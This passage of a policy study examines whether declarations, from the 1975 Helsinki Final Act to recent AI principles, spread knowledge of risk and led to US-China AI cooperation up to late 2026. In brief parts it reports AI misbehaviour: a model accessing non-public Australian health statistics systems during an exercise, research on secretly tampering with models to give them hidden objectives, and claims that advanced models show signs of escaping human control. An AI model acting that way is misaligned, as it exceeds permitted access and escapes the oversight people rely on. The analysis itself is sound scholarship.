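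Morgan accepts that Gorbachev might have pursued much the same policies without the Helsinki declaration, and claims only that it shaped how, and how fast, the Soviet order collapsed. That seems about right, since the declaration gave a reforming leader useful arguments but could not have brought one to power.

In the Final Act, states also promised to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, a much more precise commitment that gets less attention. A follow-up agreement in Stockholm in 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 and added inspections, and in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Gorbachev had overruled the chief of the Soviet general staff to make the army comply with these measures.

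### Attacks on computer networks, 2015

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under the best-known norm, a state should not use cyberattacks to intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. Under others, states should not attack each other's computer emergency teams, and should help a country under attack that asks for it.

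The United States wanted to protect civilian networks without a new treaty that might restrict its own forces. China and Russia wanted the United Nations to take a larger role, and earlier that year they had circulated their revised code of conduct on information security. The eleven norms mostly leave out foreign content, the code's most disputed subject. This made agreement possible, but it also meant that the norms did not cover most information risks.

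On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and both governments again blamed Russia. Also in June 2017, a new group of UN experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks.

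Governments continued to support the norms. All UN members endorsed them in 2021, and a second group of experts explained each one. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, and in 2025 its members agreed to set up a permanent forum. But in February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network disabled thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Western governments also attributed this attack to Russia.

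The wording of the norm on infrastructure leaves room for argument. It covers activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", but states disagree about what that law forbids. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Because the norm also refers to damage, a government could argue that even a proven intrusion did not break it if the hackers had not yet damaged anything. American officials may want to keep that argument available, since the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had itself placed software in Russia's power grid.

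The norms have given victims a common language for accusations and led to a practical tool, the contact directory. Governments also deny attacks that break the norms instead of defending them, which Finnemore and Sikkink might take as a sign of a norm, but states denied secret attacks long before 2015. There is little evidence that the norms have stopped an attack a government wanted to carry out.

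### Stealing business secrets, 2015

The United States and China made a narrower promise the same year. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole designs and business plans and passed them to Chinese companies. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with such thefts, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, a senior Chinese security official flew there to negotiate. On 25 September, Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete.

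The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, which both countries wanted to continue. It did not forbid thefts like the recent one from the US government's personnel office, in which hackers linked to China took the personal records of more than 21 million people. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose. If hackers copied the plans for a jet engine, an investigator would have to work out whether the plans were meant for the air force or an airline supplier, and in China the same company might serve both.

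The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese government. It counted about 60 break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016, a fall of more than 80%. Few declarations between rivals have comparable measurements.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested several causes, including the charges against the officers, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The threat of sanctions could explain why the decline continued in the summer of 2015, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the pledge, which China made to avoid them. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it noticed. If the work passed from easily detected military hackers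 to more skilful ones in the civilian intelligence service, some of the apparent restraint was better concealment.

The two governments set up ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline, and met three times by the end of 2016. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule in November 2015. Under President Donald Trump, relations worsened and the US resumed its accusations. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies, partly by hacking the firms that managed those companies' computers. American officials said this violated the pledge. China denied the charges.

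Most likely, pressure persuaded China to reduce a kind of theft that had begun to harm its interests, and the pledge made clear to both sides what would count as enough. It also let Xi step back without admitting anything. Once the two countries were in a trade war, China had less to lose by resuming the theft.

### What the successful cases had in common

| | Space, 1963 | Restraint, 1972 | Helsinki, 1975 | Cyber norms, 2015 | Cyber theft, 2015 |
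|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fairly high | Very low | Mixed | Mixed | Fairly high |
| Shared interest | Strong | Avoiding nuclear war, little else | Weak on human rights | Partial | Weak, but China feared sanctions |
| People at home who used the text | Few | Mainly American critics | Dissidents, later reformers | Few outside government | American companies and prosecutors |
| Follow-up meetings | Regular | Summits and joint bodies | Regular | Regular | Regular until 2017 |
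| Detecting breaches | Mostly easy | Easy to see actions, hard to judge them | Easy with local witnesses | Slow and disputed | Partial |
| Result | Binding treaties | Mutual accusations | Little at first, then support for reform | Repeated breaches | A fall in thefts, then new charges |

Precision helped when it let outsiders recognise a violation. Anyone could tell whether a country had claimed the Moon or announced a large military exercise. In 1973, everyone could see the aircraft carrying weapons to the Middle East, but they could not agree on whether a promise had been broken. Better monitoring of AI would therefore do little to show whether a state had broken a principle as loose as "responsible" use.

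Rivals kept precise commitments only when they had a reason to. In space, they had a shared interest that survived many bad years in superpower relations. The cyber theft pledge depended more on the threat of sanctions, and China's restraint weakened as its relations with Washington worsened. Regular meetings do not explain why some declarations worked better than others, since diplomats kept meeting about the cyber norms while the attacks continued. Meetings were more useful when officials raised a specific complaint, such as the case of a named prisoner or an unannounced military exercise.

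Helsinki is the only case in which citizens made up for a lack of shared interest between governments. This took more than a decade, and many of them lost their freedom. Their success may also be hard to repeat. In the same historians' discussion, Vladislav Zubok points out that China's leaders have always resisted the principles of the Final Act, while Soviet leaders saw themselves as Europeans and wanted acceptance from the rest of Europe. A government that has studied what happened after 1975 might sign only AI principles that its citizens could not use against it.

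Five cases cannot prove any of this. If each of the five features in the table were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember declarations that led to a treaty or a scandal better than those that led to nothing. Some of the cases are also connected. The agreements of 1972 and 1975 were part of the same thaw in the Cold War, and Obama and Xi welcomed the UN experts' report on the day they announced their own pledge. Success also depends on who is judging. The Soviet leaders who signed the Final Act to strengthen their system would hardly have considered its later use a success.

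## Whether AI principles have spread knowledge of risk

Governments adopted their first shared AI principles in 2019. The Helsinki Final Act took more than ten years to have much effect, so it is too early for a final judgement on the AI principles. But seven years is long enough to look for signs that governments have learned something. These signs are easy to misread, because similar wording, better understanding and changed practice are often hard for outsiders to tell apart.

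After signing a declaration, the two governments with AI systems on their power grids might both write in their national strategies that AI must stay under human control, but this is only similar wording. An energy official might learn that operators who rarely step in lose the skill to do so, and explain this to a minister, which would show understanding. The grid company might then change its practice by making its operators run the network by hand one day a month.

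Copying the wording of AI principles, understanding a risk and changing practice can each happen without the others. Civil servants can copy a sentence from a UN text without thinking about it, an official can understand a danger but have no money to deal with it, and a company can start drills because its insurer demands them. Even when all three happen, a declaration of principles may not be the cause, since governments also learn from accidents, published research and what new models can do.

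### Similar words, different meanings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI from companies, governments, universities and other organisations. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

The organisations often meant different things by the same word. Some used "transparency" to mean publishing a system's source code. Others wanted developers to disclose what data they used, what the system could not do or how much they had invested in it. A company that described its system's limits in detail but kept the code secret could therefore meet one organisation's definition of transparency and fail another's.

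None of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied came from a Chinese organisation. A group of Chinese institutes and companies published the Beijing AI Principles too late to be included, but Boyes (2019) thought they were consistent with the principles the study had found. The OECD and G20 texts cannot explain this early agreement, because governments adopted them only in May and June 2019. More likely, the diplomats used words that experts and companies had already made common.

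### What national strategies have in common

More than 70 countries have published national AI strategies since 2016, according to political scientist J.P. Singh's Project Syndicate essay *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (2026). Singh's team found that European Union countries share one set of priorities and Latin American countries another, while the United States and China do not cluster with any other state.

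The underlying paper, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, covers 53 of these countries, the EU and six organisations linked to the United Nations. It uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation, in which a computer finds words that tend to occur together, groups them into topics and treats each document as a mixture of those topics. An imaginary strategy might be 70% a topic with words such as "startup" and "investor", and 30% a topic with words such as "patient" and "clinic".

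The results depend on how many topics the researchers ask for and on two other settings, so Singh and colleagues built thousands of models with different settings. They merged nearly identical topics, reducing about 2,400 possible topics to 18, and then measured how strongly each topic appeared in each country's documents.

China's topic focused heavily on scientific theory, unmanned equipment and military hardware. The American topic included benchmarks, tests for bias and the federal system of government. Canada also had its own topic, so a country can have one without being in a great-power rivalry.

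The UN organisations also mostly had their own topics. UNESCO's main topic, for example, appeared in only one national strategy, that of France, where it has its headquarters. Singh and colleagues found no apparent top-down influence from international organisations in the national plans, except in the EU and perhaps in the World Bank's dealings with developing countries. If principles spread as Finnemore and Sikkink described, national plans would probably contain more of the UN's language.

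However, this is weak evidence about what officials know. The method counts words, so a strategy that warns of AI escaping human control would look much like one that dismisses the idea. Some clusters may also reflect language. One label for the Latin American topic includes "axis", because plans in Spanish call their main aims *ejes*. The strategies are mostly plans for economic growth, and many are older than the principles, including China's, which dates from 2017. The wording also doesn't show whether anyone paid for the plan, which is why an earlier study by the same team for the Stimson Center looked at the money and institutions behind each strategy as well.

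Siddiqui and colleagues studied fewer documents in more detail. In April 2024 they collected 44 American and Chinese policies, company papers and draft laws, and extracted 430 passages about risks and ways to govern them. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people. The two countries' concerns overlapped at least moderately on every kind of risk except privacy. They overlapped most on unreliable systems and on users being told too little about how systems work.

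Some of the overlap was superficial. The US government was asking how much AI would help someone make a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already find online. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused to give a recipe for a nerve agent might pass a test for illegal content but still be dangerous if it helped a chemist fix a failed reaction.

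Wording about a risk can also disappear while people still know about the risk. In 2024 a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. By September the committee was giving a similar warning in a different document, so its members presumably knew about the danger throughout. Many of the American passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

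One detail in the study suggests that knowledge of risk spreads through published research. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, referred in a white paper to tests that American developers were running on their models. Tencent could have read about these tests whether or not China had signed any shared principles.

### A report that Bletchley produced

The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest attempt to spread knowledge that has resulted from shared AI principles. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it to help build the shared scientific understanding of AI's risks that they had promised. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Researchers would have published most of the underlying studies without the report, but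 officials would have had to find and compare them on their own.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. They have full control over its content and do not recommend policies. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on the drafts. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated experts for the second edition. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, and Russia did not nominate anyone either.

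American experts still contributed more to the second edition than Chinese experts did. The writers included researchers from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One member of the writing group came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and two professors at Tsinghua University served as senior advisers. The reviewers included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese company. The US government could therefore stay away without excluding American researchers from the report, while China's government had a formal link to it through its nomination.

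The network is also fairly small. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, worked on Siddiqui's comparison of Chinese and American documents, and Ben Bucknall, a chapter lead, led the study of safety research that rivals could share. Haas would expect this overlap in an epistemic community, but it makes agreement between these works weaker evidence than if unconnected people had written them.

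### What the report teaches about political and information risks

The second edition has a section on influence and manipulation. It summarises persuasion experiments, most of which measured changes of opinion in much the same way as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Three of them allow a comparison with human persuaders:

| Subject | Participants | Effect of AI, in percentage points | Effect of humans |
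|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |

In the propaganda experiment, AI texts nearly matched those professionals had written for real covert campaigns. Bengio and colleagues are cautious about applying this result outside the laboratory. They report that AI produced only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms had flagged as misleading.

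The evidence on forgery is more worrying. In one study, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, warning labels raised people's success rate at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%. The Bletchley Declaration lacks this kind of detail, which would give an official good reason to confirm a suspicious order through a second channel instead of relying on a colleague to recognize the voice.

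The report gives much less attention to political risks. None of its eight sections on risks is mainly about election interference, concentrated power or crises between states. The closest it comes is a short passage on *tampering*, in which someone secretly interferes with a model during development so that it later behaves as they want. A few people could use this to gain hidden influence over AI systems that a whole government relied on. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but it is not yet clear whether anyone could do this to a major developer's model undetected. Political risks get less attention partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise from the most advanced AI.

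An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The second edition used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026, agents often completed tasks that take a person a day or more.

The report has reached readers in China. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, covered it and quoted Bengio and Clare. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised it for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Neither article shows that an official learned anything new. The report is therefore good evidence that a declaration can create teaching material, but much weaker evidence that it has taught decision-makers.

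### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has set up its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, the idea came from a 2024 report by an advisory board that UN secretary-general António Guterres had created. Guterres argued that AI policy "cannot be built on guesswork" and that countries need facts they can trust and share.

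The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not government representatives. No more than two may come from one country. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but two of its members are American and two are Chinese.

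The United States voted against the panel less than two years after leading the Assembly's first resolution on AI. American officials objected to the UN's role in governing AI, so the vote does not show that they had come to doubt the risks. But it does make the panel less likely to work as Haas described, because the US government has made clear that it does not want this kind of advice from the UN.

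The panel's first report informed the opening session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings, an American think tank. All 193 UN members could take part, compared with the 29 countries behind Bengio's report. The panel may matter most to governments with few AI experts of their own. The United States and China have plenty, so they have less to learn from it about the technology, but they could learn how each other's experts see the same evidence.

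### China's safety framework and its revision

TC260 published China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The committee warned of many risks, including that AI could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. It also warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. It described information risks such as the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", including fake news and interference in other countries' internal affairs.

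The *Global AI Governance Initiative* clearly had some influence on the framework. The committee presented the framework as a way to carry out the initiative, and the passage on other countries' affairs closely follows the initiative's wording. But the initiative was China's own statement, published about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The framework therefore shows a government turning its own principles into more detailed guidance. It does not show the government learning from a text it shared with rivals.

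A second version followed in September 2025 and paid more attention to loss of control and to the misuse of *open models*, which anyone can download and change. New models are a likely reason. Between the two versions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open model that people around the world could run without the company's supervision. No major declaration from those twelve months would explain the change.

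The framework is guidance, so it is still more a change in wording than in practice. Chinese regulators require companies to test generative AI before offering it to the public, but those rules have mostly covered illegal or politically sensitive content. A company could satisfy them without finding out whether its model can help someone write a computer virus.

### What developers test for

Chinese developers' work is better evidence of practice. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. According to GCSP, it requires models to be tested for extreme risks before release. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and large-scale persuasion.

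Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability in the Chinese documents they collected in April 2024, although Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public. Fifteen months later, Shanghai AI Lab was testing models for this capability. Most exceeded the lab's early-warning level, but none reached the level it considered unacceptable.

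The Bletchley summit could plausibly have contributed to these tests. It led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition covered manipulation, and a Concordia AI staff member helped to write it. Concordia AI then worked on the Shanghai framework. But it was already publishing on AI safety in October 2023, the month before the summit, and its researchers could read American studies of persuasion themselves. The declaration may have given them better contacts and more standing at home without teaching them anything they would not have learned otherwise.

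Western companies' safety frameworks have a similar history. Anthropic published the first, which ties stronger safeguards to a model's measured abilities, in September 2023, also before the Bletchley summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks. By the end of that year, 17 Chinese companies had signed similar safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies worldwide that published or updated a framework in 2025. The summits probably helped this existing practice spread by getting companies to make a specific promise with a deadline.

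Companies usually apply their frameworks in response to a test result. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make biological or chemical weapons. One study that year found that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems in virus laboratories. The three companies could not have used a principle that AI should be safe to identify which models needed the added safeguards.

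The US government has also moved towards testing while rejecting international rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. GCSP describes the order as focused on cybersecurity. The US had just voted against the UN panel, so it was probably acting out of concern about what new models could do to American computer networks rather than following UN principles.

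### A warning in the party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

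Sheehan's point about the outlet matters because party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the leadership finds acceptable. An official who had hesitated to raise loss of control in a meeting could now quote the essay. Its publication does not show that the leadership agrees with every sentence or will slow down Chinese companies. The essay is also about global governance, and China has been promoting a new international organisation for AI, so a frightening account of the risks helps its case for one. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, China gains if other countries become more cautious, so they should discount the warning.

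Still, a ruling party does itself some harm by telling its own members that a technology it promotes could end in disaster, so the essay is more informative than the same words would be in a speech at the United Nations.

Shared principles can explain only part of its content. The idea that humans must keep control of AI appears in many declarations, including China's own, but the claim that today's models already show signs of slipping out of control does not. That claim must ultimately rest on tests or incidents. The principles may have made it acceptable to discuss loss of control, which became urgent because of how real models behaved.

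### How to tell the teachers apart

Each possible source of knowledge should leave different traces.

| If governments learned mainly from | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Shared principles | Countries that signed to change more than similar countries that did not |
| Published research | Officials and companies to cite particular studies |
| Incidents | Sudden changes after an accident or attack, above all in the country where it happened |
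| More capable models | Countries and companies with the strongest models to act first, whatever they had signed |

Research and capable models seem to explain the Shanghai tests and the safeguards of 2025 better than principles do. But nobody has properly made the comparison in the first row, and simply counting the signatories that act would overstate a declaration's effect. Suppose 20 countries sign a declaration and 20 similar ones do not. Over the next two years, the number of signatories that require safety tests rises from 4 to 12, while the number of non-signatories that do so rises from 2 to 8. Since six countries made the change without signing, the declaration might account for only about two of the eight signatories that did. Even those two may have signed because they were already planning to act.

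This method cannot separate the United States from China on the early texts, since both accepted most of them. Researchers could instead compare the risks a text mentions with those it omits. The Bletchley Declaration mentions disinformation but not elections or concentrated power. If governments learned about risks from the declaration, their knowledge of disinformation should have grown faster than their knowledge of the two omitted risks. Even if it did, the drafters may have chosen disinformation because governments were already learning about it.

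The most direct evidence would come from asking officials a factual question, such as how much of a chatbot's effect on someone's opinion remains after six months. Asking whether AI persuasion is dangerous would reveal little, because anyone who has skimmed a declaration knows the expected answer. Researchers could give a summary of the evidence to 100 officials chosen at random from 200, then question all 200 a few weeks later. If 60 of those given the summary and 40 of the others answered correctly, the summary would have taught about 20 people the answer. Washington and Beijing would probably not let outsiders test their officials like this, but some of the other governments that nominate experts to Bengio's panel might.

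## Whether the United States and China have moved from principles to cooperation

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. It would be their first joint arrangement for handling AI emergencies. The agreement followed more than two years of statements, refusals and interrupted talks.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Position by early December 2026 |
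|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | No second round under President Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No public way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | A first round in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | No public rules on what to report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum" guardrails and, by the American account, human involvement in major military action | "Minimum" left undefined |

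### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their country's technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

After Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike most AI principles, this one concerns a particular weapon and decision.

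The statement required little of the United States, which had published the same policy in 2022 and made a similar promise with Britain and France that year. In May 2024 an American official had urged China and Russia to do the same. The news in Lima was that China's leader agreed to say it too. China had probably never planned to let a machine launch its missiles, so the statement may not have changed its behaviour, but Washington learned something from it about Beijing's public position.

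Neither side could check the other's command system. The statement also covered only the final decision, so an AI system could still produce a false warning that leads a president to launch. Officials had few chances to work out the details because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025 France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. Vice-president JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Less than a year earlier, under Biden, the United States had led a UN resolution with many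 of the same general aims.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American position on international rules had hardly changed since Paris, so neither the refusal to sign there nor the signature in New Delhi is a good guide to that position.

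### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of direct AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that this benefit to Washington would give Beijing a reason to say less.

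*What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells a CNN report from 18 September that a chatbot's error nearly caused a confrontation. During the conflict between the United States and Iran that spring, an American military intelligence analyst used the chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It wrongly reported that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

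This information risk nearly became a political one, although nobody had tried to deceive anyone. An urgent call to Beijing might have helped if the Americans had been willing to reveal what they suspected, but a shared promise to fight disinformation would not have.

Two days after the CNN report, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks. Sing Tao Daily's *China and the US to Resume AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) reported that Bessent said the plans included an emergency hotline and the aim was to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape human control.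 The White House and the Chinese government announced the agreement on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington.

The Huxiu article infers from these dates that the mistake about the ship led to the channel, but neither government has said so. The leaders had agreed on new talks in May, long before CNN's report, but American officials would have known about the incident much earlier than the public, so it could still have influenced them.

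### Two versions of the September agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
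| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The U.S. and Chinese governments' accounts differ even on what to call artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. But *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, refers only to AI.

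This could cause problems unless both sides treat the terms as synonyms, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An American official who did not want to report an embarrassing failure could argue that the chatbot in the ship case was not superintelligence. In Keohane's theory, earlier agreements should save negotiators from arguing about basic terms, but seven years of shared AI principles had not done that here.

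Both texts also leave out what counts as an incident. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they should report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu reported in September that Bessent led the American side, that China had not clearly named a counterpart, and that the two sides had not yet agreed who decides whether a threat is serious.

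Officials on both sides seem to have known about these gaps. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that they planned to discuss specifics in November. The account suggested that the two countries first agree on a common scale of risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. The account also said deepfakes could damage trust in society, a danger the September agreement does not name.

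Bessent described the American plans in a speech on 10 November. Through the dialogue, the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Bessent also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list either of these two topics.

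It is unclear whether the November session took place. The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen opened. On 24 November, Caixin's *China–US AI Dialogue: What Should Come Next?* (2026), an opinion article by Abiri, still had a caption saying the next dialogue was due that month. This suggests that officials had not held it alongside the summit, though a caption is weak evidence. Abiri wanted the two countries to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the dialogue from reporting accidents to preventing them.

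### What an alert would tell the other side

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An incident from June 2026 shows how this might happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

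If a model from an American company had broken into a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have had to judge whether it was an accident or espionage. Suppose they expect 20 of every 100 such break-ins to be accidents and 80 to be deliberate. Suppose also that the United States reports 18 of the 20 accidents through the channel, but passes off 8 of the 80 deliberate attacks as accidents too.

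China then receives 26 reports, of which 18 are true, so a report raises the probability that a break-in was an accident from 20% to 69%. The United States stays silent about the other 74 break-ins, and only 2 of those are accidents, so silence lowers the probability to 3%. The table shows how these probabilities change with American behaviour.

| Accidents the US reports | Attacks it passes off as accidents | Chance of an accident after a report | Chance of an accident after silence |
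|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the reports are cheap talk and China learns nothing from them. An alert would be more convincing if it included something a spy agency would not want to hand over, such as a full record of what the model had done.

The channel could also make things worse. Before it exists, Chinese officials would read little into American silence. Once they expect the Americans to report nearly every accident, they would take silence as a sign of guilt. If an American official decided that an accidental break-in was too small to report and Chinese officials disagreed, the Chinese would be almost certain that it was an attack. The two governments therefore need to agree on which incidents to report before they rely on the channel. The 1963 hotline did not have this problem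 because neither side expected a message after every minor event.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions made with AI. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

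The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The report does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi may have agreed in general terms and Bessent then made them more specific, or China may have preferred not to publicise the promise. Either way, it would be hard to hold China to a commitment known only from an American official's interview.

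Even Bessent's version is weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, although it covers far more weapons and operations. A human who is "involved" in a decision may not control it. The ship operation would have met this standard even if it had gone ahead, because analysts, pilots and commanders took part at every stage. It was stopped only because one senior analyst checked the chatbot's work. A more useful promise would require someone to confirm the facts from a source that does not depend on the same AI system.

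"Major" is also open to interpretation. Boarding one cargo ship might not count as major until the other side opened fire. And an outside observer who saw aircraft take off could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

The promise probably did not require the United States to change its plans much, because a Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a public promise could help an officer in either country resist pressure to remove people from decisions, especially if both governments published it in the same words.

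Trump also told NBC that the leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. They "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An undefined minimum has the same weakness as "unilateral advantage" in the Basic Principles of 1972, since each government can decide for itself whether it has complied.

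### Cooperation on accidents, competition over chips

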